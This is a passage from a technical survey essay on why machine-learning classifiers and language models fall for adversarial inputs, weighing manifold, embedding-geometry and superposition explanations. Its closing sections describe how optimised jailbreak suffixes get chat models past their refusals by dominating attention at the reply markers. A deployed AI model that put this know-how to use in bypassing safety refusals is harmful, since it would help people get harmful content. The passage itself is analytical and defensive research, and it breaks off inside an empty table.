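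Their experiment on mouse genes probably illustrates this. The classifiers had to tell segments of real genes from copies in which half the letters had changed at random. Several three-letter groups in DNA can code for the same building block of a protein, so swapping one group for an equivalent leaves the protein unchanged. Such swaps, affecting 9–10% of the letters, reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. Naive Bayes fell from 88.5% to 8.7%, although it used only 256 four-letter patterns and had 100,000 training sequences. DNA has no large vocabulary to produce accidental matches. Real genes tend to favour some groups over their equivalents, and the classifiers may have learned to rely on this.

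Kuleshov and colleagues tested adversarial training in embedding space only on the gene LSTM. The training raised accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9% and left accuracy on unaltered sequences almost the same, at 94.7%. They infer that discrete models have two weaknesses, to small movements in embedding space and to the choice of symbols. This would explain why the training helped only partly, but results from a network that reads a four-letter alphabet are weak evidence about models with tens of thousands of tokens.

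The argument also depends on the altered texts being natural. In tests with 100 reviews, people gave the correct label to 93% of the originals and 87% of the altered versions, and rated the writing almost equally, at 2.37 and 2.38 out of 5. When other raters compared 500 altered reviews with their originals, they gave 57% of them one of the top two scores for similarity and 19% one of the bottom two. Some edits obviously failed to produce an ordinary text with the same meaning, such as one that changed the "second worst" Thai food the writer had ever eaten to the "second largest".

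### Two embeddings that measure meaning differently

An attacker can try to fool a classifier with a paraphrase, using a second model to check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) argue that these attacks exploit differences between the two models' embeddings. A paraphrase may barely move the second model's embedding but move the classifier's embedding a long way.

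They describe small paraphrases of a text by a vector $u$, as if one could reword a text by any amount in several directions. Let $J_P$ and $J_M$ be the matrices of first derivatives that convert $u$ into a displacement of the reference model's embedding and of the classifier's. The squared lengths of these displacements are approximately $u^{\top}Bu$ and $u^{\top}Au$, where $B=J_P^{\top}J_P$ and $A=J_M^{\top}J_M$. With a meaning budget $\eta$, the attacker's problem is to

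$$\text{maximise } u^{\top}Au \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^{\top}Bu\le\eta^2.$$

At the maximum, the gradients of the two squared lengths must be parallel, so

$$Au=\lambda Bu.$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by $u^{\top}$ shows that $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda^*$, corresponds to the worst direction, so the classifier's embedding can move by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$.

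Suppose there are only two directions, one that makes a sentence more formal and one that makes it wordier. A unit step towards formality moves the reference embedding by 2 and the classifier's by 3. A unit step towards wordiness moves them by 1 and 2. If the two directions do not interact,

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},$$

and the solutions satisfy $(9-4\lambda)(4-\lambda)=0$, so $\lambda$ is 2.25 or 4. Formality moves the classifier's embedding more per step, but wordiness moves it more per unit of meaning budget. With $\eta=0.1$, the attacker can take a step of 0.05 towards formality, which moves the classifier's embedding by 0.15, or a step of 0.1 towards wordiness, which moves it by 0.2.

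A large movement need not change the answer. If the classifier's score depends only on the unit direction $w$ in its embedding space, the most that an attacker can change the score is $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, where

$$\Sigma_w=w^{\top}J_MB^{-1}J_M^{\top}w.$$

If the score in the example depends only on the direction that formality affects, $\Sigma_w$ is 2.25 and the attacker can change the score by 0.15. An input 0.18 from the decision boundary would keep its label, even though its embedding can move by 0.2.

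This account doesn't need a data manifold. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari contrast it with splitting a displacement into tangential and normal parts. The worst-case paraphrase may be ordinary English. However, the reference embedding sets the budget, and it may not reflect a change in meaning that a reader would notice.

They tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial news, with a Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They built the matrices for each of 185 sentences from a median of 35 generated paraphrases. For the median sentence, $\lambda^*$ was about 30 times $\Sigma_w$. The square root of that ratio means that FinBERT's embedding could move about five times as far overall as in the direction that affects the answer. With continuous mixtures of tokens instead of paraphrases, it could move about eleven times as far. Most of the differences between the two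 models therefore have no effect on the classification.

The theory overestimated the number of successful attacks. At the largest budget, it predicted that about 97% of the sentences were vulnerable, but the generated paraphrases changed FinBERT's answer for only about 39%. This is partly because a few dozen paraphrases cover the possible directions poorly. With only four paraphrases per sentence, FinBERT's answer changed for 11% of the sentences.

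The linear approximation probably contributes too. In the test with mixtures of tokens, it was accurate up to a reference distance of about 0.03, but the nearest real paraphrases were about 0.25 away. Real paraphrases may be too large a change for a theory based on first derivatives.

### Concepts with too many dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the region of input space that a model assigns to each concept. They call the set of all images that a network confidently labels "cat" the network's perceptual manifold for cats. If this set extends in far more directions than the set of images that people recognise as cats, it will contain vast numbers of inputs that look nothing like a cat and will pass close to almost every picture of something else.

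To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident. They measured the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio, which equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions. For a standard classifier of small CIFAR10 photographs, the samples had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20.

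They use a toy model to connect dimension with fragility. If the concept is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with $D$ coordinates between 0 and 1, the part of the squared distance from a random image that is perpendicular to the ellipsoid averages

$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

With $D=3{,}072$, this falls from 510 at $d=10$ to 2 at $d=3{,}060$. In their simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

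Across 18 networks, the set had fewer dimensions and lay farther from random images when the network was more robust. Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. A few samples from these networks looked like dogs, horses or deer, but most samples from all 18 looked like noise.

The sampling method may produce part of this pattern. Each sample starts as noise, which varies equally in all coordinates, and the search stops once the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, each sample stays close to its starting point and keeps most of the noise's dimensions, so the high dimension and the short distance are largely the same finding.

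The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets everything a network accepts as a cat against photographs of cats alone, though a person would also accept drawings and noisy pictures. But the samples show that the networks confidently classify images that people would see as noise.

Salvatore and colleagues say that leaving the data manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold. In Salvatore and colleagues' account, an adversarial example can be on or off the manifold, as long as it lies in the region the network assigns to the wrong concept.

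All of their experiments concern vision. They only conjecture that something similar holds for language, where a model may give a particular next token a high probability after exponentially many gibberish sequences. This is plausible because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one string in $10^{50}$ had a given effect, about $10^{52}$ would have it. This might explain why searches for adversarial suffixes succeed, but it is less relevant to the burrito review, where both the original and the edited text are readable.

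### Obfuscated prompts among clean ones

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, report that some heavily altered texts have nearly the same embeddings as ordinary ones. They studied detectors for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to a language model inside other text. They generated clean sentences from templates, then made three kinds of altered prompt, with 10,000 examples of each. Two kinds had instructions at the start or end. The third kind, called obfuscated prompts, combined fragments of instructions with look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and emoji.

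Three small models of the BERT family learned to tell clean prompts from obfuscated ones with about 99% accuracy. In the final layer of one, DistilBERT, the closest clean and obfuscated prompts were 1.02 apart, while two clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average. Mashaido and Das call this overlap latent embedding collapse and see it as a hidden weakness in an accurate detector.

The smallest distance is for a single pair of prompts, but the average distance between clean and obfuscated prompts was 24.34. The standard deviation of the distances, 4.51, is about what we would expect if 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay within the clean cluster and the rest were about 25 away.

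That 4% overlap may be ordinary classification error, visible in the layer where the model makes its decision, rather than a separate weakness that the accuracy figures miss. DistilBERT misclassified about 0.7% of all the prompts. If most of these were obfuscated, they would make up nearly 3% of the obfuscated class, so many of the overlapping prompts may be ones it misclassified as clean. The disguises are also applied at random, so some prompts may have hardly changed. Mashaido and Das give distances only for DistilBERT, and sentences generated from templates are more alike than real prompts, so the proportion could be quite different for other models or real prompts.

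### Readable text can still be unusual for the model

Defenders of the off-manifold conjecture can reply that a text may read naturally to a person but be unusual for the model. Replacing "garbage" with "junk" leaves an ordinary sentence, but its contextual embeddings could still fall in a region with few training examples. Nguyen and Luu found that attacked reviews lie farther from the generated manifold than natural ones. This fits the reply, although the attacked reviews could also lie farther away because they crossed the decision boundary.

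Automatic fluency checks do not establish whether adversarial texts are ordinary inputs. The language model Kuleshov and colleagues used in their check processes only three words at a time, so it can miss words that fit their neighbours but clash with the rest of the text. A neural classifier combines information from the whole text, and might represent a text with such a clash in an unusual way.

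But the reply weakens the conjecture. A manifold of all natural texts would include the edited one by definition, so "off the manifold" must here mean "unlike the training texts". People who regard adversarial texts as ordinary errors would agree that models make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

The two views still make different predictions about which edits will succeed. If accidental or misleading correlations cause the failures, replacement words associated with the wrong class in the training data should cause more errors than other words that move the embedding equally far from the training texts. If distance from the training texts causes the failures, both kinds of replacement should cause similar numbers of errors. Neither Kuleshov and colleagues nor Nguyen and Luu made this comparison.

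## The view that token embeddings do not form a manifold

Splitting a displacement into on-manifold and off-manifold components requires tangent directions at the original text. If a string is glued to the edge of a sheet of paper, no single set of tangent directions fits the point where they join. A step from the join along the string is entirely on-manifold relative to the string's direction, but can be entirely off-manifold relative to the sheet's. Robinson and colleagues argue in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that the embedding tables of real models contain irregular points like this join.

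A finite set of points can reveal the shape of a surface it lies on, which answers the possible objection that a vocabulary has no surface because it is finite. The useful question is whether some smooth surface could have produced the points. If the surface may bend without limit, the answer is always yes, because a curve with enough turns can pass through any finite set of points.

The test therefore assumes a minimum reach (the limit $\Delta$ in the theorem on adversarial risk), which rules out surfaces with very tight bends. If the test rejects a smooth surface near some token, the embeddings there either are irregular or lie on a surface that bends too tightly.

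### Counting neighbours

For each token, Robinson and colleagues count the tokens within a radius $r$ and estimate the dimension from the slope of a log-log plot of the count against $r$. Near a point on a smooth surface, this slope should be constant. If it changes significantly, with a p-value below 0.001, they reject the manifold hypothesis for that token.

They also test a more permissive hypothesis, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. A ribbon 2 mm wide is a simple example. For a disc centred on the ribbon's midline, doubling the radius from 0.5 mm to 1 mm quadruples the area of ribbon inside it. Doubling the radius from 10 mm to 20 mm only doubles the area, because the disc already covers the full width. The slope is thus 2 at short distances and 1 at long ones. The ribbon's length is the base $S$, and the strip across it at each point is a fibre. For a whole space $T$ of this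 kind, they prove that the volume within $r$ is

$$V(r)=\begin{cases}O\big(r^{\dim T}\big) & r\le\rho\\ V(\rho)+O\big((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\big) & r\ge\rho,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the radius at which the ball first reaches past the edge of the space. Since the base has fewer dimensions than the whole, the slope can only fall as the radius grows. A significant rise therefore rejects the fibre bundle as well. On the sheet with the string, a ball centred on the string contains only string until it is large enough to reach the sheet, and then the slope rises.

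Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the method. For "#", the slope stays at about 53 throughout, so increasing the radius by 1% takes in about 70% more tokens. For "¢", the slope changes at a radius of about 3.9, which counts against a manifold but not against a fibre bundle. For "$", the slope changes at 3.8 and then rises at 4.0, and the rise counts against both. None of these changes reaches the 0.001 threshold, so the plots show how the test works but are not evidence of irregularity.

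The slope can rise even on a regular surface. The theorem describes the limit of small radii, but in these plots even the closest neighbours are more than 3 units away. If tokens cluster densely in one part of a flat sheet, the slope at a token just outside will rise when the ball reaches the cluster.

### Which tokens fail the tests

Robinson and colleagues tested every token in GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics) and Pythia 6.9B (from a family of models built for research).

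| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are close to what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance, about 50 tokens each for GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each for Llemma and Mistral. The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If the p-values in its token lists are adjusted too, all 195 rejections of the manifold hypothesis are meaningful; otherwise, many could be false alarms. Even then, multiplying each model's smallest p-value by the model's number of tokens gives less than 0.01, so at least one token per model passes a strict correction. These tokens are "Xan" in GPT-2, "clojure" in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral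 and "psychotic" in Pythia.

One such token is enough to show that the embeddings are not a manifold with the assumed reach, but the token may still have tangent directions. For example, a smooth ribbon also fails the manifold test because its slope falls, yet every point inside it has two tangent directions. The slope rose at only 23 of the 195 tokens, 19 of them in GPT-2.

The irregular tokens have no obvious common feature. Robinson and colleagues describe those in GPT-2 as tokens that can only start a word, but of the 68 tokens they list, only 45 are marked that way. We can't tell whether 45 is unusual without knowing what share of the whole vocabulary starts words. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but the list includes "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman".

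Mistral and Llemma have the same vocabulary, but no readable token appears on both of their lists. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that training makes each model's geometry distinctive. However, the lists would also barely overlap if most of their entries were false positives.

They suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities. "Affect" and "monitor" can be nouns or verbs, and the fragment "aunder" completes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But most common English words have several meanings, so a few examples are weak evidence. A picture of part of Mistral's vocabulary seems to show sharp points at "ember" and "P", and pinches, like those between linked sausages, at ":" and "ly". Of these four tokens, only "ember" is on the list of rejections. The picture also compresses 4,096 coordinates into three, which can make separate parts of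 a shape appear to touch.

The variation in dimension across the vocabulary is broader evidence against a single manifold. At smaller radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. According to Robinson and colleagues' conference poster, the estimates form separate peaks, one for numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, one for single English words, and one mostly for word fragments. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion without a formal test, describing the embeddings as a stratified manifold, a set of smooth pieces that can have different dimensions.

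Some of these estimates are hard to believe. For Llemma, all three quartiles at smaller radii are 4,096, the number of coordinates in each embedding. With a slope that steep, the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to the entire vocabulary as the radius increased by 0.25%. The value of 4,096 is probably a limit of the estimation method rather than a measured dimension.

### Whether irregularities reach the output

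Robinson and colleagues argue that giving a model a longer context cannot reliably smooth out an irregular embedding table. Sequences of two points from the sheet with the string have two dimensions if both points lie on the string, three if one does, and four if neither does. The dimension varies for sequences of any length. Their general lemma, that the product of a non-manifold and a manifold is never a manifold, has some exotic exceptions, but it holds for changes of dimension like this one.

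They then ask whether the irregularities survive the model's layers. Suppose that a smooth surface of dimension $d$ contains all the token embeddings, that each embedding has $\ell$ coordinates, that the context is $w$ tokens long, and that one records $m$ tokens of output. If

$$m>\frac{2wd}{\ell}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\ge m,$$

then a generic transformer maps the set of input sequences into the output without tearing it or joining separate points. A join or a change of dimension in the input would therefore still be there in the output.

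The first condition is $m\ell>2wd$, where $wd$ is the dimension of the space containing the inputs and $m\ell$ is the number of coordinates in the recorded output. An object can generally avoid crossing itself in a space with more than twice as many dimensions as it has. For example, a closed loop of string drawn on a page may have to cross itself, but in three dimensions a slight nudge removes any crossing. The result comes from *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025). It concerns the continuous vectors from which the model draws its output tokens, since a printed word cannot change by a small amount.

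With the median dimensions at smaller radii, Mistral needs 97 output tokens and Pythia needs 217, both well within the paper's context of 4,096. GPT-2 needs 1,038, slightly more than its context of 1,024, and Llemma needs 8,193. With the much lower dimensions found at larger radii, all four models meet the condition.

The surface has to contain every token, including those with the highest local dimension, so a median is the wrong quantity here. This may not matter for Mistral and Pythia, because their upper quartiles, 220 and 235, would require only 441 and 471 tokens, and the condition fails only if $d$ is 2,048 or more.

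A more serious limitation is that the theorem's result is only generic, meaning that it holds for all functions outside an exceptional set, and an arbitrarily small change is enough to leave that set. Two lines drawn at random in space almost never meet, for example, but they can be drawn so that they do. Training can similarly lead to an exceptional function, because it pushes a model to ignore some differences, such as those between two spellings of a word, and a model that ignored one completely would map two inputs to the same output. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained model.

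A persistent irregularity also does not make the output unstable. A function that halves every distance keeps every join and sharp corner in its input, but it shrinks small differences. How far the output moves after an edit depends on how steep the model's function is, which the shape of the set of tokens does not determine.

Robinson and colleagues nonetheless predict, in their published abstract, that if one of two prompts with the same meaning contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt "will likely exhibit less stability". They inferred this from the geometry and from other researchers' reports that models are sensitive to wording. They did not compare responses to prompts with and without irregular tokens, and they leave that comparison to future work. A fair test would use replacement words that are equally common and equally far from the original word, so that only the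 irregularity differed.

Even if irregular tokens cause instability, the ones found so far are too rare to explain most adversarial texts. If an attacker replaced ten words with random GPT-2 tokens, the result would include one of the 68 irregular ones about 1.3% of the time. An attacker could choose irregular tokens deliberately, and the test may have missed others, but word-substitution attacks often succeed with ordinary synonyms such as "junk" for "garbage".

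### Smooth structure in deeper layers

The irregularities might also matter less if they were confined to the embedding table. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) accepts that input embeddings do not form a manifold but proposes that contextual embeddings lie close to one from the first layer onward. On this view, the model's processing creates the smooth surface.

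Mabrok ran Wikipedia passages through six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and collected about 1,800 vectors at each layer. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rose to a peak of 19 to 22 in the middle layers and then fell. The peak was nearly the same in models with 768 coordinates as in models with 2,048. A second estimator, which uses more neighbours, gave slightly higher values at every layer except the embedding layer, where its values were much higher. Mabrok considers this anomaly consistent with Robinson and colleagues' result.

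Repeated words may be a simpler explanation for the anomaly. A word like "the" occurs many times in 1,800 positions of text. Before the first layer, its copies differ only in their position vectors, and in the Pythia models they are identical, because those models add no position vector to the embedding. Repeated points could easily distort an estimate based on distances to neighbours. Robinson and colleagues counted each vocabulary item once, so their test does not have this problem.

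A low estimated dimension also doesn't establish that the surface is smooth. TwoNN would give a value between 1 and 2 for the sheet with the string, without showing that the shape is not a manifold. Mabrok did not test the later layers with Robinson and colleagues' method or any other that could reject a manifold.

The curvature measurements are more relevant. Mabrok fitted a flat surface to each vector's nearest neighbours and found that only about one part in 100,000 of the variance lay outside it. This is strong evidence of low curvature only if the number of neighbours was much larger than the dimension of the fitted surface, since a flat 20-dimensional surface can always pass exactly through 21 points. The sample of 1,800 vectors is also sparse, so sharp features smaller than the gaps between vectors would go unnoticed. Halving the typical gap on a 20-dimensional surface would take about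 a million times as many points.

Mabrok's theory conflicts with the claim that processing creates the manifold. It describes each layer as a smooth, reversible map from one manifold to the next, starting from a manifold that contains the token embeddings. Such maps cannot remove a join or a change of dimension, so if the starting set is not a manifold, no later set can be one.

The conflict disappears if the layers can merge different inputs. The persistence theorem suggests that they often must merge them, because a single contextual embedding has too few coordinates to keep all long texts apart. With Mistral's median dimension of 48, one vector of 4,096 coordinates meets the condition $\ell>2wd$ only for texts of up to 42 tokens. For longer texts, irregularities at the input may disappear at a given position even if they survive in the whole output, and new ones may form.

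Mabrok expects some irregularities in the later layers. When context settles which meaning of an ambiguous word applies, the vector may move quickly between distant regions, producing a fold or a sharp point. A small edit may also change which attention head dominates. Mabrok calls this a discontinuous jump, but attention weights normally change continuously, so a very steep change is more likely. Mabrok expects these irregularities to make up a negligible part of the surface. But adversarial edits are not random, and an attacker searching for large changes in output may find them.

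### The split at the input and in later layers

The split between on-manifold and off-manifold parts is unreliable at the input, even for tokens that pass the tests. A test that fails to reject a smooth surface does not show that one exists. The estimated number of tangent directions also varies greatly between tokens, so the expected off-manifold share of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is over 97% at a quarter of the tokens and below 31% at another quarter. An attack might therefore appear to leave the manifold more at some tokens than at others only because the estimated dimension differs.

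Defenders of a smooth surface can argue that it only bends more tightly than the test allows. The surface would then still have tangent directions, but they would not be useful for token swaps. A swap is a long step between two points on the surface, and the split counts more of that step as off-manifold when the surface bends more tightly.

Even if token embeddings do not form a manifold, one can still calculate the displacement $E(b)-E(a)$ and estimate its effect from the gradient, because the model is defined between tokens too. The distance from a continuously perturbed embedding to the nearest real token also remains meaningful, though it is always zero for an actual token swap.

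Robinson and colleagues' tests provide no direct evidence about a split made in a later layer, the source of most support for the off-manifold conjecture in text. Mabrok's results make it more plausible that tangent directions exist there, at least at typical points. Before relying on them, a researcher could estimate the dimension around the text at several radii, as Mabrok suggests, and check that it stays the same. If it changes, distance to a set of natural texts is a safer measure. Nguyen and Luu's generator, for example, allows for separate clusters and needs no tangent directions.

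## The view that internal features and attention explain the failures

Two edits can move a text's vector the same distance and leave it equally far from the data manifold, yet only one may change the model's answer. Interpretability researchers explain such differences by the features each edit activates. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". On this view, which features an edit activates matters more than whether it moves the vector off the manifold.

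The usual theory gives each feature $i$ a direction $v_i$ of length one, and treats a contextual embedding as a sum of these directions, $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature. A later layer reads feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features, and it is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. But a space with $m$ coordinates has at most $m$ perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $m$ features must use overlapping directions for some of them, which is known as superposition. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores about 128,000 possible next tokens from a vector of 4,096 coordinates, so some of the token directions must overlap.

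### Three features in a plane

Suppose a news classifier represents each story with two coordinates but has three topic directions: $(1,0)$ for sport, $(0,1)$ for business and $(0.6,0.8)$ for technology. Moving a story's representation by 1 along the sport direction raises its technology score by 0.6 and leaves its business score unchanged.

This is enough to produce an adversarial example. A story with one unit of evidence for business and half a unit for technology is correctly labelled business, but adding 0.2 units of evidence for sport changes the label to technology.

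| Evidence (sport, business, technology) | Vector | Sport score | Business score | Technology score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.5 | (0.3, 1.4) | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.5 | (0.5, 1.4) | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.42 |

Each unit of evidence for sport raises the technology score by 0.6 relative to the business score. A unit of real evidence for technology raises that difference by only 0.2, because it also raises the business score. With three coordinates and perpendicular directions, each score would equal the evidence for its topic, and adding evidence for sport could not change the prediction from business to technology.

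In natural inputs, interference usually stays small because few features are active at once, and a network can learn thresholds that filter out weak signals. But an attacker can combine many weak signals. If 500 features each overlap with a target by 0.04, activating each by 0.05 adds 0.002 per feature, which raises the target's score by 1 in total. In text, however, the attacker has to find a token whose fixed displacement activates a useful combination.

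### Evidence from toy models

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition causes vulnerability by training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 coordinates and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack more features into the same space when features are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active to produce 30 networks with different amounts of superposition. They attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

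In the reverse test, adversarial training made the toy networks more robust and reduced the number of features they represented per coordinate. The arrangement of feature directions seems to matter as well as the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped where features pointed in opposite directions along the same line, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

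Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, focused on how features are arranged. Their toy network receives several pieces of evidence for each class, compresses them into a few coordinates, and must output the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can always be computed, so they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the true class.

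If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network scores the original class and the target class, the most efficient perturbation is

$$\delta\propto W^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

In the news example, the formula gives $(0.6,-0.2,0.2)$ for turning business into technology, so sport changes the most. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction the formula gives, compared with about zero for random directions.

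That agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows the gradient, so the two would agree even if the directions were perpendicular. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

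The controls are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many coordinates as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of coordinates fixed, adding classes steadily reduced robustness. Shi and colleagues object that the first control changes the network's width relative to the number of classes. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if a network of fixed width could represent the same features without overlap, which is impossible when there are more features than coordinates.

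The toy networks also suggest why some attacks work on several models. Two networks with the same arrangement of features have the same weaknesses, even if one arrangement is rotated, because rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged. When the classes in the training data were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. That figure rose to 98% when correlations between classes forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

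### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image classifiers built like language models, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation pushed towards each class and how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack direction, then correlated the two. They left out the original and target classes because those would match automatically. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two coordinates and 0.16 when it had ten.

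A high correlation is hard to avoid with two coordinates, because those two numbers determine all ten class scores, and any change towards the target also moves the other scores. The result describes how the attack's effect spreads between classes, but not how easily the attack succeeds.

Another of their measurements counts against superposition in this layer as the main cause. Widening the layer from two coordinates to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose from about 58% to 89%. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably cite this small gain as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But if overlap in the narrow layer were the main cause, removing most of it should have helped more. The attacks may instead exploit superposition in earlier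 layers, which the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

Measuring superposition in earlier layers requires finding the features first. Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on activations from versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that differed in robustness. Activations from the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active features, which they interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust training may also make a network ignore fine detail in images, leaving less to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues warn that nobody has tested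 such alternatives.

A different measure gave a different answer. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of an autoencoder's total activity, and from these shares an effective number of features:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$, whereas shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Adversarial training sometimes increased $F$ while making image classifiers more robust. The increase occurred when large networks were trained on simple tasks, and $F$ decreased when the task was hard or the network was small. Bereska and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

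I think this claim is too strong, because $F$ can increase without more overlap if the network has spare coordinates. But the increase does undermine the simple prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features. Shi and colleagues conclude more narrowly from the debate that controlled examples link overlapping features to vulnerability, but that nobody knows how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

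None of these attack experiments used a language model. Superposition is probably common in language models, but no one has tested whether word substitutions exploit it. Superposition could also act together with spurious token correlations, because a word that happens to predict a class may acquire its own feature direction.

### Attention captured by suffixes

Direct evidence from inside language models comes mainly from adversarial suffixes. In current chat models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so adding a suffix doesn't change the contextual embeddings of the original request at any layer. If the model then complies with a request it would otherwise refuse, the cause must be in the vectors at or after the suffix.

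Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced that cause using 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful requests, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. Chat software inserts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped these markers from attending to the suffix, previously successful attacks consistently failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix stopped the attacks only occasionally.

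They also paired successful and failed attacks on the same request and copied the attention outputs at the markers from the successful run into the failed one. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that information passing from the suffix to the markers causes the attacks to succeed, at least in this model.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, they divided the attention output $Y$ at the last marker into a sum of contributions. The dominance score of a part with contribution $Y_T$ is

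$$D_T=\frac{Y_T\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

If the suffix contributes $(2,0)$ and the request contributes $(0,1)$, then $Y=(2,1)$. The suffix's score is 4/5 and the request's is 1/5. The scores of all parts always add up to 1, so if one part's score rises, the combined score of the rest must fall.

The optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, averaged over the upper half of the layers. The other text included irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten attempts to get past the safeguards. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more strongly. Suppressing this dominance at least halved the attacks' success and did little harm to the model's usefulness.

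This suggests that the model fails to refuse partly because little information about the harmful request reaches the position where the reply begins. Some of that information must still reach the reply, because a model that lost the request entirely could not answer it. Later positions can attend to the request directly, and the dominance score at one marker doesn't cover them. The score also measures only how much a part contributes to the output, not what that contribution means.

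### Shifts along concept directions

*From Stories to Features*, by Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), examines what changes at the last marker. They had language models write about two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they subtracted the average activation on stories about one concept from the average on stories about the other. Projecting an activation onto the resulting direction indicates which concept is more strongly present.

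They compared the vectors at the last marker with and without a suffix in three chat models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). The suffixes shifted the vectors towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". The shifts were present before the models began to reply, so the models' own harmful words did not cause them.

Scherbakov and colleagues chose the concepts for their relevance to safety and alignment, so the safety-related labels are less surprising than they seem. Each direction also measures a contrast, so a shift towards harmful content could reflect a weaker tendency to refuse rather than a stronger one to cause harm. A weaker tendency to refuse would fit Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that the request's contribution fades.

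Scherbakov and colleagues tested for causation by pushing the models' activations in the opposite direction. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Suffix alone | Suffix and push against the concept shifts | Suffix and random push |
|---|---|---|---|
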